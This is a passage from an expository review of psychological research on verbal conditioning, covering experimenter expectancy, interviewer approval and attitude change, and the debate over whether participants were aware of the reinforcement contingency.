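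Experiments in ordinary conversation are a weaker reply to the hypothesis account, because people try to work out what a listener likes even outside an experiment. Someone in a waiting room who finds that a stranger agrees with their views and enjoys their stories will probably offer more of both, and may know why. To rule this out, researchers would have to question people carefully enough to detect a thought as ordinary as "he seemed interested".

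### What the experimenter wants and expects

Experimenters can get the result they expect by keeping a dishonest or careless record, or by causing the result themselves. Rosnow and Rosenthal give the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1904, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was watching the questioner, who unknowingly leaned forward slightly when the tapping should begin and straightened up when the right number came. Hans did worse when he wore blinders and when the questioner did not know the answer.

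An experimenter who says "good" could give something away in the same way, through tone of voice or expression. In most studies the experimenter both expects the effect and wants it, so it is hard to tell whether the expectation or the desire matters. Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966) separated the two in *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*. They used a version of Taffel's pronoun task, which is not much like a conversation but makes miscounting difficult. Sixty women from a Boston secretarial school wrote down each sentence and read it aloud. After the first 20 sentences, the experimenter started saying "good" after sentences with "I" or "we".

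The experimenters were 19 male graduate students in engineering and applied physics at Harvard. Each found last-minute instructions on his desk that told him whether to expect his participants to condition well or badly. Rosenthal and colleagues also tried to influence which result he hoped for. They had already told him that his participants would resemble him in personality, and the instructions said either that people who condition easily are quick learners or that they are "like putty in the hands of advertisers and salesmen". An experimenter who read that they were quick learners would presumably want his participants to condition, because it would reflect well on him.

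This table gives the average rise in sentences beginning with "I" or "we" between the first 20 sentences and the last 20.

| | Expected conditioning | Did not expect conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted conditioning | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Did not want conditioning | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The women said "I" and "we" more often for all ten experimenters whose wishes matched their expectations, including those who neither wanted nor expected an increase, but for only five of the other nine. Neither the experimenters' expectations alone nor their wishes alone explain this pattern.

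Rosenthal and colleagues had not predicted this, and attributed it to the experimenters' mood. Men told that quick learners condition well, and that their participants would do so, had in effect been told that they were clever, while those told that pushovers condition well, and that their participants wouldn't, had been told that they were independent-minded. The rest had been told that they were slow or easily led, and perhaps they said "good" without conviction. The women rated the flattered experimenters as more courteous and more casual. They also tended to rate them as having more expressive voices, and women who gave higher ratings for expressiveness tended to change more.

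This explanation may well be right, but it was made up after the fact, and the women rated the experimenters on 28 scales, so some of the differences could be chance. Another possibility is that women who doubted what they were told about the experiment watched more closely for what the experimenter seemed to like. The experimenters said that the task tested verbal ability, and only 18% of the women who saw a flattered experimenter believed this, compared with 46% of the others.

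The result makes it hard to dismiss verbal conditioning as merely experimenters finding what they hope for, because the effect was just as large for those who expected no effect and would have preferred not to find one. It also suggests that the same word, following the same responses, can work or fail as a reinforcer depending on how someone says it. Experimenters who fail to repeat a result may therefore not have given the same reinforcer, even if they followed the instructions exactly.

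The experimenters' expectations may also have affected how many people seemed aware. On the more searching of two questionnaires, 17% of the women clearly knew the contingency and another 8% had a vague idea of it. Of the women whose experimenter expected conditioning, 7% were clearly aware, compared with 25% of those whose experimenter did not expect it. The difference was not statistically reliable, although an earlier experiment by Rosenthal and other colleagues had also found that awareness could depend on what the experimenter expected. If so, the many studies in Krasner's review that found no awareness may have done so partly because their experimenters did not expect to find any.

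The women who scored high on a test of the need for social approval were less likely to report the contingency, though they were no more likely to change what they said. The correlation with reporting was modest (−0.30). Rosenthal and colleagues suspected that these women had realised it was polite not to see through the experiment. If that guess is right, the people most eager to please would also be the ones whose denials of awareness are least reliable, which would be a problem for research on people who readily agree.

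Some of the women's guesses could even have worked against the reinforcer. Several thought the task measured how self-centred they were by counting how often they used "I", which gave them a good reason to avoid the word even if the experimenter said "good" after it. A few of the women who knew the contingency said they had decided whether to go along with it, as the hypothesis account would predict.

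### Approval in therapy

Greenspoon had argued that therapists who claimed not to direct their clients were doing so every time they said "um-hmm". Carl Rogers was the obvious test case because he meant to accept whatever a client said. In *Reinforcement and non-reinforcement in Rogerian psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax examined recordings of Rogers's therapy. He found that Rogers's warmth and empathy varied with what the client was saying, and that the kinds of talk Rogers responded to with more warmth and empathy tended to become more common.

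This would be expected if Rogers was conditioning the client unintentionally. His approval was genuine and continued for much longer than a half-hour chat, and he was trying hard not to steer the client. If his approval did steer the client, the contingency can arise without either person intending it.

The recordings can't show that it did, however. Clients often gain insight as therapy goes on, and a therapist who is pleased by this will sound warmer when it happens, so the warmth could follow the progress without causing it. Verplanck's students could stop agreeing and see whether people stated opinions less often, but Rogers had no reason to withdraw his warmth as a test, and it would have been a poor way to treat a client. The recordings also can't show whether a client had noticed what Rogers responded to, because a client who had worked out that he liked to hear about feelings would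 sound much the same as one who hadn't.

Experimenters tried to fill this gap by holding interviews that resembled therapy and deciding in advance which remarks to reinforce. They mostly chose statements that people made about themselves. The results are hard to reconcile. J. M. Rogers found in 1960 that an interviewer could change how often people made negative remarks about themselves, but not positive ones. Two years later, Babbitt studied attitudes to the self and could condition only positive statements, and in only one group.

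Results were equally mixed for the interviewers' techniques. Restating what the client has said is a large part of Rogers's method. In Verplanck's conversations, paraphrasing had produced both the largest change and the smallest. Merbaum compared restatement with murmurs like "mm-hmm" and mild approval like "good", and found that only restatement significantly increased people's emotional remarks about themselves. In Adams and Frye's interviews, however, murmurs increased personal remarks and restatements reduced them.

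One problem is that a restatement such as "So you feel your father never listened" might come across as sympathy, as a request for more, or as a sign that the subject has been dealt with. Interviewers also find it difficult to reinforce consistently. Krasner pointed out that nobody manages to respond to every remark of the chosen kind in continuous talk, so the client gets only intermittent reinforcement. Many interviewers also had to ask questions to keep people talking, and a question directs a conversation much more openly than a murmur does.

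Even where approval changes what a client says, it may not change much else. The people in J. M. Rogers's experiment who had altered their remarks about themselves showed no significant change in anxiety or emotional adjustment. In a case Rickard, Digman and Horner described the same year, a therapist rewarded a patient for sensible remarks and mildly punished delusional ones. The patient expressed fewer delusions to that therapist, but not to other therapists. A behaviourist would say that the therapist had become a cue for sensible talk, but it is at least as plausible that the patient had learned that this therapist did not want to hear the delusions.

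## Interviews in which agreement itself was rewarded

Verplanck's speakers could earn a nod for any opinion, but other psychologists rewarded people only for taking a particular side. In their experiments, an interviewer reads out statements about one issue, the person agrees or disagrees with each, and the interviewer says "good" only after answers that favour that side. If those answers become more common, the person has moved towards the position the experimenter picked in advance.

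### Why the statements point both ways

Some of these interviews in the 1960s were about pay television. Suppose the interviewer says "good" whenever an answer favours it, and the person is given two statements, "Pay television would bring us better programmes" and "Pay television would be a waste of money". To hear "good" both times, the person has to agree with the first and disagree with the second.

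If all the statements were like the first, people might agree more and more often as the interview went on. This could mean that they had warmed to pay television, or only that they had got into the habit of saying "agree". Using both kinds of statement separates the two possibilities:

| What has changed | "Better programmes" | "A waste of money" |
|---|---|---|
| The person likes pay television more | Agrees more | Disagrees more |
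| The person has a habit of saying "agree" | Agrees more | Agrees more |

When equal numbers of statements favor and oppose pay television, a habit of agreeing adds about as many answers against it as for it, so the overall score hardly changes.

An interviewer can encourage a habit of agreeing without praising anyone. Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, studied interviews that test how people understand survey questions. Some interviewers asked directly whether the person had understood a question in a particular way, while others let the person explain. People who were left to explain volunteered other interpretations more than four times as often. Conrad and colleagues concluded that direct questions can encourage people to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, especially if they are younger or have less education.

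Wording the statements both ways also creates a difficulty for the idea that reinforcement strengthens responses automatically. The person hears "good" after saying "agree" to one statement and after saying "disagree" to the next, so strengthening either word would not produce the effect. The reinforcer would have to strengthen "answers that favour pay television", a class with no shared sound or grammar, unlike the plurals that Salzinger's speakers had learned to say with a particular ending. A behaviourist can reply that people have been taking sides all their lives, so a side can be a response class like any other. That is possible, but people would still have to understand each statement well enough to know which answer supports which side, even if they never notice when the interviewer says "good".

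These interviews are also short. Someone who starts out evenly divided on a dozen statements will hear "good" about six times, and someone who firmly opposes the rewarded view may never hear it.

### "Good" works and "mm-hmm" does not

Donald Hildum and Roger Brown ran an early experiment of this kind in 1956 to study interview bias, the possibility that an interviewer's polite responses could distort the answers. As Maxwell describes it, they used 15 statements worded both ways, and people answered each on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Saying "good" reinforced favourable answers, but saying "mm-hmm" did not.

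The murmur had worked for Greenspoon, but after a definite answer to a survey question it probably means only that the interviewer has heard the answer and is ready to go on. "Good" sounds more like a judgement. This fits Mandler and Kaplan's finding, from the same year, that a sound's effect depended on what people took it to mean.

Hildum and Brown's participants seemed to know very little about what had happened. Eight of 20 had noticed the interviewer saying "good", but only one of them thought it meant approval. One person had noticed "mm-hmm". Nobody thought the interviewer's reactions had influenced their answers.

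That last finding doesn't show that people were unaware of the contingency. A person may know that "good" follows favourable answers and still believe that their own answers were honest. It is also more embarrassing to admit to being influenced here than in Greenspoon's experiment, where a psychologist's murmur merely prompted words such as "forks". Few people like to think that their opinions depend on a stranger's encouragement.

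If the 12 people who didn't notice "good" also changed, the hypothesis account has a harder time explaining it. But the average shift may have come mostly from the eight who noticed. The other 12 may also have heard the word and forgotten it, since it is easy to forget when it follows an answer in an interview about something else.

### Asking again a week later

In the simplest version of the design, the same interviewer who says "good" also records the answers, so any change may be politeness that ends with the interview. Chester Insko addressed this in 1965 by measuring attitudes a second time. Interviewers telephoned students at the University of Hawaii to ask what they thought of a proposed springtime Aloha festival, and said "good" after answers on one side. A week later, in a quite different setting, the students answered a written survey about the festival. Insko could still detect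 the effect of the phone call.

Nobody said "good" during the survey, and the telephone interviewer was absent, so the result is hard to explain as politeness to them. It also shows that the effect can carry over from spoken to written answers, which would not happen if people had only learned a habit of saying "agree" at certain moments.

But a student who remembered the call might have wanted to be consistent, since it may feel a little foolish to tell one stranger that the festival is a good idea and another that it isn't. Opinions on this topic were also easy to influence, because most students had probably never thought about a springtime festival. A few words of approval could create a lasting opinion about a festival without affecting someone's religious or political views.

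William Scott had already tested the effect of approval on people who started with an opinion. In an experiment published in 1957, students debated in front of their classmates, arguing for a view they did not hold. The class then voted for a winner, but Scott had fixed the result. Students who "won" moved towards the view they had argued for, and those who "lost" did not. In 1959 Scott repeated the experiment with some changes and found that the winners' new attitudes had lasted at a follow-up.

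Because Scott decided who won, better arguments or greater conviction can't explain why the winners changed their views more than the losers did. But the vote differed from "good" as a reward. It came once, after a whole speech, so it could hardly have strengthened one answer after another. Winning also gave students reason to think the arguments they had made were better than they had seemed, and they may have changed sides for that reason.

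Scott's result seemed to conflict with an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. They paid students to tell the next participant that a dull task had been enjoyable, and those paid $1 later rated the task more highly than those paid $20. Festinger argued that saying something you don't believe is uncomfortable, and that people who lack a good enough excuse reduce the discomfort by coming to believe what they said. He thought $20 was a good enough excuse but $1 was not. On this view, larger rewards should produce less change in belief.

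In Bobby Calder's *Attitude change and attitude attribution* (1973), 108 women told a waiting participant that a dull task was interesting. When doing so had unpleasant consequences, a larger reward produced less attitude change in women who had a choice and more in women who had none. Neither effect appeared without unpleasant consequences.

This makes Scott's finding less puzzling, since someone assigned a side in a debate has an excuse for arguing it. Scott's winners and losers also had the same incentives before they spoke, and differed only in what they heard afterwards. Unexpected approval after someone states an opinion needn't have the same effect as a payment promised for stating it.

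### What "good" tells people

In 1969, Insko and Robert Cialdini suggested that an interviewer's "good" influences people in two ways. First, people can infer the interviewer's opinion from it, since an interviewer who says "good" after every answer in favour of pay television presumably likes pay television. Second, praise is pleasant, so people come to like the interviewer. They then move towards the interviewer's view, and they move more if that view is further from their own. This explanation involves neither strengthening a response nor obeying an experimenter.

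In Insko and Cialdini's account, an interviewer's approval both reveals the interviewer's view and makes people like the interviewer, but one can happen without the other. An interviewer who said "good" after every answer would be pleasant but would not reveal a view for people to move towards, so the account predicts no consistent shift. One who frowned at every answer against pay television would reveal the same view as one who praised every answer in favour, but would be harder to like, so the account predicts a smaller shift than with praise.

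An experiment by Morton Goldman fits the idea that liking the interviewer matters. Interviewers praised 80 students whenever they gave answers favourable to college sports. The students' attitudes changed less when the interviewer stood close to them without making eye contact. Students should have been able to infer the interviewer's opinion from the praise in either case, but someone who stands too close and looks away is unpleasant. Goldman gave the same explanation. The students may also have been distracted, or doubted that praise from someone who wouldn't look at them was sincere, in which case they would have learned less from it about the interviewer's opinion.

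Insko and Cialdini had assumed, without measuring it, that people work out the interviewer's view from the word "good". Ostrom and Goldstein (1970) tested this assumption in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes*. Their participants were 92 women taking introductory psychology at Ohio State University, two of whom they excluded for not following the instructions. In the waiting room, each woman met a friendly young man who seemed to be another participant but was working for the experimenters.

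The man and the woman each filled in a questionnaire about themselves and their opinions, which they would later exchange. One item asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 11, that pay television was "good and beneficial to society". The experimenter then made up a questionnaire for the man, matching the woman's answers on eight of ten descriptions of personality and six other opinions, so that she would like him. For a third of the women, his answer on pay television was 11, the most favourable, and for another third it was 1. Women in both groups also had to write down his attitude, to make sure they had taken it in. The remaining women saw no answer from him to that item.

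A rigged draw then made the man the interviewer. A partition hid his face so that the women couldn't see his expression. He read out 12 statements about pay television, half for it and half against. With some of the women he said "good" after favourable answers, and with the others after unfavourable ones. He didn't know what each woman had read about his opinions, and learned which answers to reinforce only as he began the interview. This guarded against experimenters producing the results they expect much better than anything in Verplanck's conversations did.

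Afterwards, each woman estimated the interviewer's attitude to pay television. Those who had heard "good" after favourable answers rated him as more in favour than those who had heard it after unfavourable ones. This was true even of the women who had already seen his answer and copied it down.

"Good" would naturally matter to the women who knew nothing else about the man's opinion, but its effect on the other two groups is more surprising. Women who had read that he strongly opposed pay television tended to think him less opposed if he said "good" each time they defended it than if he said "good" when they attacked it. They could have decided that he was just being polite or following instructions, but they apparently treated the spoken word as evidence about his opinion even though they had better evidence in writing.

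The women gave their estimates after the interview, which weakens the evidence. As Greenspoon had argued about awareness, people may work out an answer only when someone asks them for one. The experiment shows that people can infer the interviewer's view from hearing "good", but not that they had done so early enough for it to affect their answers.

The finding also makes it harder to isolate automatic strengthening. The informed women still learned something from hearing "good", and that information could explain any shift it caused in their answers. Had they learned nothing new from it, strengthening would have been an obvious candidate. A cleaner test would be to tell people that the interviewer says "good" according to a script. If they believed this, they should no longer treat the word as information about the interviewer's opinion, but automatic strengthening should work as before.

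### Agreeing without trying to please

If Insko and Cialdini are right, approval can produce agreement simply by giving people information. A person hears "good", gathers that a sensible and likeable interviewer supports pay television, and takes this as a reason to think better of it, just as people think better of a film when they read that a friend enjoyed it. The approval doesn't have to strengthen the response directly, and the person needn't be trying to flatter anyone.

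On the hypothesis account, people guess what the experimenter wants and comply. Here they need only work out what the interviewer believes, and that belief then influences their own. An observer would see the person agree with the interviewer in either case, but only someone who complies without being persuaded is much like a yes-man. Some people may both comply and be persuaded, particularly if they have a strong need for approval.

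It would be hard to tell them apart by asking about the contingency. Someone who says "he said 'good' when he agreed with me" would count as aware on a lenient test, but may never have tried to earn anything or thought of the interview as a test of what pleased the interviewer.

Hildum and Brown's interviews don't fit this explanation well. If "good" works by telling people what the interviewer thinks, more than one person in 20 should have taken it as approval. Perhaps people can form an impression of someone's opinions without remembering what gave it to them. Ostrom and Goldstein also asked what the interviewer believed, which most people can guess, while Hildum and Brown asked what a particular word had meant. These differences would reconcile the results, but nobody showed that Hildum and Brown's participants had formed an impression of the interviewer's opinions.

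A later memory experiment gives better evidence that approval can work as information and that its effects can last. In *Interviewing Witnesses*, published in *Psychological Science*, adults watched a video and then had to answer questions about things they had not seen, knowing that they were making up the answers. The interviewer told each person that some of these answers were correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, people had developed false memories of events they had invented, and more so when the interviewer had confirmed them.

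The natural explanation for the difference is that people took the interviewer to know what was in the video. Liking for the interviewer can't easily explain it, because the same interviewer gave each person both kinds of response. It doesn't look like flattery either, since someone who only wanted to please would have no reason to remember the confirmed events better a week later. However, "Yes, that is the correct answer" is a much plainer statement than "good", and it concerned a fact the interviewer could know. An interviewer's opinion on whether pay television is good for society is weaker evidence.

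Approval can also be rewarding in itself. In *Performance changes in human conditioning*, Lombardo, Tator and Weiss (1972) gave 40 male students a questionnaire on 50 issues and had them rank those that interested them most and least. The students then pressed a switch to hear another person agree with them. Those who heard agreement on topics that interested them pressed the switch faster than those who heard it on topics that didn't. When the experimenters moved half of each group to the other kind of topic, the students given less interesting topics slowed down and those given more interesting ones sped up.

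Pressing a switch doesn't express an opinion, so the students weren't learning what to say from someone else's views. This suggests that agreement can work as an ordinary reinforcer. But every student heard agreement, and only the topic varied, so some of the difference may reflect interest in the topics. The students might have pressed just as quickly to hear a lively argument about the same topics. Lombardo and colleagues describe earlier experiments that compared agreement with disagreement and found that both affected what people did, as rewards and punishments would.

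"Good" in an interview could therefore work in both ways at once, roughly as Insko and Cialdini proposed. The same distinction applies when a user praises a language model in a chat, because the praise can give the model information about the user's opinion without retraining it.

### Did people believe what they said?

People who go along with a group in public sometimes still disagree in private and sometimes end up convinced. An interviewer who hears more favourable answers can't tell which has happened. Insko's written survey and Scott's follow-up are evidence that people were convinced, because the changes lasted after the approval stopped, but both still relied on what people chose to report.

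Experimenters who found "conditioned" attitudes by other methods had run into the same problem. In one well-known procedure, people repeatedly saw six words, some paired with pleasant spoken words and some with unpleasant ones. When people later rated the six from pleasant to unpleasant, their ratings followed the pairings. The experimenters had excluded anyone who wrote down the connection between the two lists, but Monte Page (1969) argued that many of the rest had also noticed it, understood what ratings the experimenters hoped for and cooperated. Their "attitudes" would then be responses to demand characteristics.

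That procedure is a kind of classical conditioning, in which people learn to associate one thing with another, and it does not reward any answer. Page's objection still applies to any opinion interview in which the people who say "good" also hand out the final questionnaire. It applies less well to Insko's students, who would have had to connect a survey with a phone call from the week before and guess that both were part of an experiment about praise.

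Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, proposed a way to keep people from giving merely polite answers. The experimenter convinces people that a machine attached to them can measure the direction and strength of their feelings, then asks them to predict its readings. Since nobody wants to be proved wrong by a machine, they should predict what they really feel. Jones and Sigall reported four experiments in which people believed in the machine, though it was not clear exactly why their predictions differed from ordinary questionnaire answers. The method would have been a useful check in Hildum and Brown's interviews and Insko's phone calls, but both came before it.

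Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception gives another reason to think that some of the changes were sincere. Bem argued in the 1960s that people work out their own attitudes partly as an observer would, by noticing what they say and do. A student who hears herself defend a festival several times may conclude that she likes the idea. But people discount what they say when they can see another reason for it, such as a large payment, just as an observer would discount a seller's praise for a product.

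None of Hildum and Brown's participants thought that the interviewer's "good" had affected their answers, so they had no obvious reason to doubt that those answers reflected their own opinions. If Bem was right, approval should change private opinions more when people don't notice its influence than when they know they are saying something to please the interviewer.

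## Studies that asked participants what they knew

In the early 1960s, the dispute over awareness shifted largely to how participants were interviewed. Most experimenters had asked a few general questions at the end of a session and found that hardly anyone knew the contingency. Saul Levin, who worked under Charles Spielberger, suspected that these questions failed to detect awareness. In 1961 he tested this by questioning the same people briefly and then at length.

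### Four questions or nineteen

Levin used a sentence task much like Taffel's and said "good" after sentences that began with either of two pronouns. He then asked each person 19 questions. The first four were general, like those earlier experimenters had asked, and the other 15 were more specific. Maxwell reports that three of 60 people counted as aware based on their first four answers. Another 16 counted as aware after the remaining questions.

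Levin first excluded only the three people who revealed their knowledge early in the questioning. The other 57 had increased their use of "we" significantly more than a control group, which was the usual evidence for learning without awareness. He then separated out the 16 who revealed their knowledge later, as he kept asking. They had increased their use of "we" significantly more than the other 41, who did not differ from the control group.

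A minority can easily produce an average like the one Levin first found. If each of the 16 gained ten responses and each of the 41 gained none, the average gain across all 57 would be about 2.8. Anyone who saw only that average would think that unaware people had shifted a little, when nearly three-quarters of them had not changed at all.

*The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning* (Bulgarella, 1965) reported that some people noticed "good" after only one of the two pronouns it followed, and they increased their use of only that pronoun. This also favoured the hypothesis account, because the use of both pronouns should have increased if "good" strengthened whatever it followed.

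However, Levin thought one result might be a sign of conditioning without awareness. Some of the people who still seemed unaware after 19 questions had never noticed the word "good", yet their gains were not significantly different from those of the aware people. On the hypothesis account, they should have been the least likely to change, since they had nothing to form a hypothesis about. But the comparison used only part of a group of 41, and in a small group even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

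Other experimenters who questioned people at length mostly agreed with Levin's main result, and William Brewer relied on such findings when he argued that no one had convincingly conditioned an adult. Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys used a stronger reward than "good", which may be too weak to work on people who aren't paying attention to it. As Bulgarella describes it, they kept participants in a chamber at 105°F (about 41°C), gave them a sham task, and released a puff of cool air whenever they made a particular movement, for instance of the face or mouth. Nearly everyone said they wanted the air very much, but only those who knew what triggered it made the movement more often.

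*Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* (1969) replaced the interview with an objective test to avoid the usual criticisms of interviewers. Again, only the aware participants improved. Participants given more conditioning trials did no better and were no more likely to become aware. This is hard to explain if reinforcement strengthens responses automatically, because more reinforcement should then strengthen them more.

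The results were mixed. In Thaver's *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* (1966), 96 students in Hawaii made sentences from cards that each offered a hostile verb and a neutral one. Thaver said "good" after the hostile verbs for half the students and after the neutral verbs for the other half. The 23 students classed as aware changed more than the rest, but the unaware students also began to use the rewarded kind of verb more often. However, the students answered questions only after spending 15 minutes in another room writing stories for what they thought was a different experiment, so some may have forgotten what they had noticed.

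Bulgarella also got a positive result, using a long and specific interview. People doing a monotonous task could earn a rest and a recorded joke by giving a particular response. After Bulgarella excluded everyone who was aware, one group still gave that response more often than the control group did.

### A wrong rule that works

An interviewer who listens only for the right rule will miss people with a correlated hypothesis, even in a long interview. Don Dulany showed this in 1961, when he repeated Greenspoon's procedure and murmured "mmm-hmm" after plural nouns. Nobody could state the contingency, so by Greenspoon's standard everyone was unaware. But Dixon reports that 34 people thought the experimenter was studying how their words were associated, and 11 of those also thought the murmur came when they stayed in the same category.

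According to Maxwell, this group made up about a quarter of those who heard the murmur, and took "mmm-hmm" as an instruction to continue the series and silence as an instruction to switch to another kind of thing. Bulgarella gives "diamonds, rubies, and pearls" as an example of such a series.

Some invented figures show how well this rule can work. Suppose that when a speaker changes category, one word in five is a plural noun. When she carries on from a plural noun, four in five are plurals, because "diamonds" leads more readily to "rubies" than to "jeweller". She carries on after each murmur, so her runs of plurals last five words on average. She changes category after each silence, so her runs of other words also last five words on average. Half of her words are therefore plural nouns, compared with a fifth if she had ignored the murmur and kept changing category.

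The participant would hear about 50 murmurs in 100 words instead of 20, without thinking about grammar. Nothing in the session could prove her wrong. She would take each murmur or silence as an instruction about her next word rather than a judgment of her last one, so she would have no reason to look for a better rule.

The increase in plural nouns varied with what participants had been thinking. It was clearest in the 11 people with this rule and moderate in those who thought the task was about associations but had no theory about the murmur. People with no hypothesis did not differ from the controls.

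The middle group is the hardest to interpret, because it is not obvious why they said more plural nouns than the controls if they had no idea what the murmur meant. They may have stuck to a series because they thought the experimenter wanted associations, in which case the murmur affected them only by giving them that impression. Or the murmur may have strengthened their plural nouns directly. Greenspoon's reply, that people arrive at such hypotheses afterwards, would apply to all three groups.

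Dulany ran a second experiment, using a word-association test with no murmur. People set to continue a series gave more plural nouns in response to plural nouns than people set to change category did, so the rule can produce the effect by itself. The experiment didn't show whether the 11 people had followed the rule from the start or had found it by looking back over what they'd said.

### From a hypothesis to an intention

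People can know which responses earn a "good" without trying to give them. In 1962 Dulany published a theory that separated what people believe about the reinforcer from what they decide to do. The theory has three steps before the response, and he measured each one from what people said in an interview after a conditioning experiment. Dixon reports the correlation between each step and how often people gave the reinforced response.

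| Step | What a person might think | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement hypothesis | "He says 'good' when I start with 'I'." | 0.36 |
| Behavioural hypothesis | "So I'm supposed to start with 'I'." | 0.57 |
| Behavioural intention | "I'll start with 'I'." | 0.71 |

Dulany held that only the intention controls the response directly, and that the two hypotheses matter because they lead to the intention. Someone who knows the contingency but thinks the experimenter is testing their independence may form the opposite intention, so the hypothesis about the contingency should predict behaviour worst and the intention should predict it best. The correlations followed that order, and the differences between them were statistically significant.

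The theory also predicts how strongly each hypothesis should correlate with the intention. In a simple chain, the correlation between two distant steps is the product of the correlations that link them. If the behavioural hypothesis works only through the intention, its correlation with the intention should be about 0.80, because 0.80 times 0.71 is 0.57. By the same reasoning, the reinforcement hypothesis should correlate with the intention at about 0.51. Much lower figures would mean that people's beliefs also affected their responses without going through their intentions, a possibility that the falling correlations alone can't rule out.

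Dulany later expanded the theory to cover what people want. In *Awareness, Rules, and Propositional Control* (1968), the strength of an intention is a weighted sum of two products:

Intention = w₁ × (belief that the response brings the reinforcer × value of the reinforcer) + w₂ × (belief about what one is supposed to do × motivation to comply)

Because the terms are multiplied, knowledge has no effect if the person doesn't care. Someone who is certain that "I" earns a "good", but doesn't value hearing it and has no wish to oblige the experimenter, scores zero on both products and should stay at their baseline rate. The hypothesis account can therefore allow for aware people who don't change. McPhee (1975), in *A Reconceptualized Model of Message-Attitude-Behavior Relationships*, adapted Dulany's model to study how messages affect attitudes and behaviour.

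A 1964 experiment by Hare, Hislop and Lattey is a problem for both versions. According to Thaver, they reinforced people for selecting certain pictures. The participants noticed the reinforcement and said they tried not to let it bias them, but their choices still shifted in the reinforced direction. If they were telling the truth, their responses went against their intentions, which Dulany's theory does not allow. But they may have had a motive for saying so, since resisting an experimenter is more dignified than going along.

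The pattern of correlations has another possible explanation. Participants described their intentions after they had finished responding, and "What were you trying to do?" is very close to "What did you do?" A woman who has just begun 50 sentences with "I" will find it natural to say that she meant to, but she has less evidence about what made the experimenter say "good". The three correlations would then rise in the same order even if nobody had formed an intention beforehand.

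### Catching the moment of awareness

In 1934 Edward Thorndike and Robert Rock read words aloud and asked people to reply with the first word that came to mind. They said "right" when the reply might follow the word in a phrase, and "wrong" when it concerned the word's meaning. Correct replies increased gradually. Thorndike and Rock reasoned that anyone who had worked out the principle would have improved suddenly, so they concluded that people had learned without awareness.

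Irwin and three colleagues tested that reasoning the same year by telling some people the principle. These people improved gradually too, because applying a rule quickly takes practice even when you know it. Averages can also hide sudden changes. Suppose five people each jump from five correct responses per block to 15, one person in each of five successive blocks. The group's average will rise smoothly through 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, even though each person improved suddenly.

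In 1964, Douglas DeNike lined up participants' results by the moment each person became aware of the contingency, and compared what they did before and after it. He reinforced words that refer to people, as Matarazzo and colleagues had, and stopped participants after every 25 words so that they could write down their "thoughts about the experiment". Only participants whose notes showed that they had identified the contingency increased their use of the reinforced words, and the increase came in the same block as their first correct note.

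This is better evidence than an interview at the end, and it makes Greenspoon's explanation harder to defend. If people had changed before they noticed, at least some should have shown an increase a block or two before they wrote anything about it.

But within a block of 25 words, either improvement or awareness could have come first. A speaker could begin saying more words for people at the fifth word, notice the contingency at the 15th, and write it down after the 25th. Maxwell reports that DeNike himself suggested that stating the contingency might be both a result of earlier improvement and a condition for improving further.

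Postman and Jarrett had repeated Thorndike and Rock's task earlier, in 1952, asking people after every 20 words whether they could state the principle. According to Bulgarella, those who eventually stated it had begun to improve significantly before they did so, while those who never stated it did not learn a significant amount. This result may differ from DeNike's because the two studies asked different questions. Someone with a vague hunch could write it down as a thought in DeNike's study, but might not yet feel able to state a principle.

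Postman and Philbrick then tried a simpler rule. People answered each word with a number, and the correct number was one less than the number of letters in the word. People who could not state the rule still improved, though never as much as those who eventually could. But someone who noticed only that longer words seemed to go with bigger numbers would have been right more often than chance and still failed to state the rule.

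Stopping people to ask what they are thinking may prompt thoughts they would not otherwise have had, which should make more of them aware. Michel Hersen questioned people repeatedly during training, but only a small percentage ever became aware. Those few improved more than the others. Hersen suspected that the questions had interfered with the task.

Later experimenters found a less intrusive way to measure awareness. In *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning*, Weidemann and Antees studied people learning to blink at a signal, a form of classical conditioning. During the session, participants pressed a button to show how strongly they expected the event that made them blink. Awareness and the conditioned blink developed in parallel. The method would also suit verbal conditioning if the experimenter asked people to predict when they would next hear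 "good".

Spielberger and DeNike summarized the case for the hypothesis account in *Descriptive Behaviorism Versus Cognitive Theory in Verbal Operant Conditioning* (1966). They treated a report of awareness as evidence of a mental state that explained the participant's other verbal behaviour, whereas their behaviourist opponents treated the report as more verbal behaviour to be explained. In support, they could cite the close match between reports and behaviour. People improved in the block where they first mentioned the contingency, and on the pronoun they had noticed. A theory of automatic strengthening can accommodate each of these findings but would not have predicted them.

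### What an interview can create or miss

Behaviourists replied that a long interview can itself make people aware of the contingency. Thaver suggests that if an experimenter asks enough questions, even people who showed no conditioning will end up stating it, especially in a simple task. Repeated questions about pronouns and the word "good" make it easy to guess what the experiment was about.

Suggestion alone can't explain Levin's result, because it should have worked about as well on everyone. After his 19 questions, 41 people were still unaware, and the 16 who became "aware" during the later questions were those who had changed most. A behaviourist has to add that people who had changed found it easier to recognise the answer, because they could recall a long run of sentences beginning with "we". In 1962 Greenspoon compared the problem to the chicken and the egg. Page made the same point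 about the experiments on pleasant and unpleasant words. If nobody knows when awareness arose, its correlation with conditioning doesn't show which came first.

Leonard Krasner and Leonard Ullmann raised wider objections in a 1963 review. They argued that what people report depends on the cues they are given, their personality and the atmosphere of the experiment. Reporting awareness is itself verbal behaviour, so an experimenter can reinforce it. The same difficulty arises with language models, whose training also covers what they say about themselves. Krasner and Ullmann concluded that anything that makes people easier to condition may also make them readier to report awareness, so conditioning and reported awareness could occur together without either causing the other.

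In Verplanck's card-sorting experiments, the rules people stated changed readily in response to feedback. When the experimenter said "Wrong" on every trial, people took longer to come up with each rule, and the rules became stranger. One student proposed sorting the cards by whether the object pictured "can be used to carry opium". Eventually people said that their minds had gone blank. Someone sincerely looking for the right answer would also abandon one wrong rule after another, so this does not show that the rules were idle talk. According to Dixon, Dulany argued in 1963 that the gap Verplanck reported between people's rules and their card placements was a statistical artefact.

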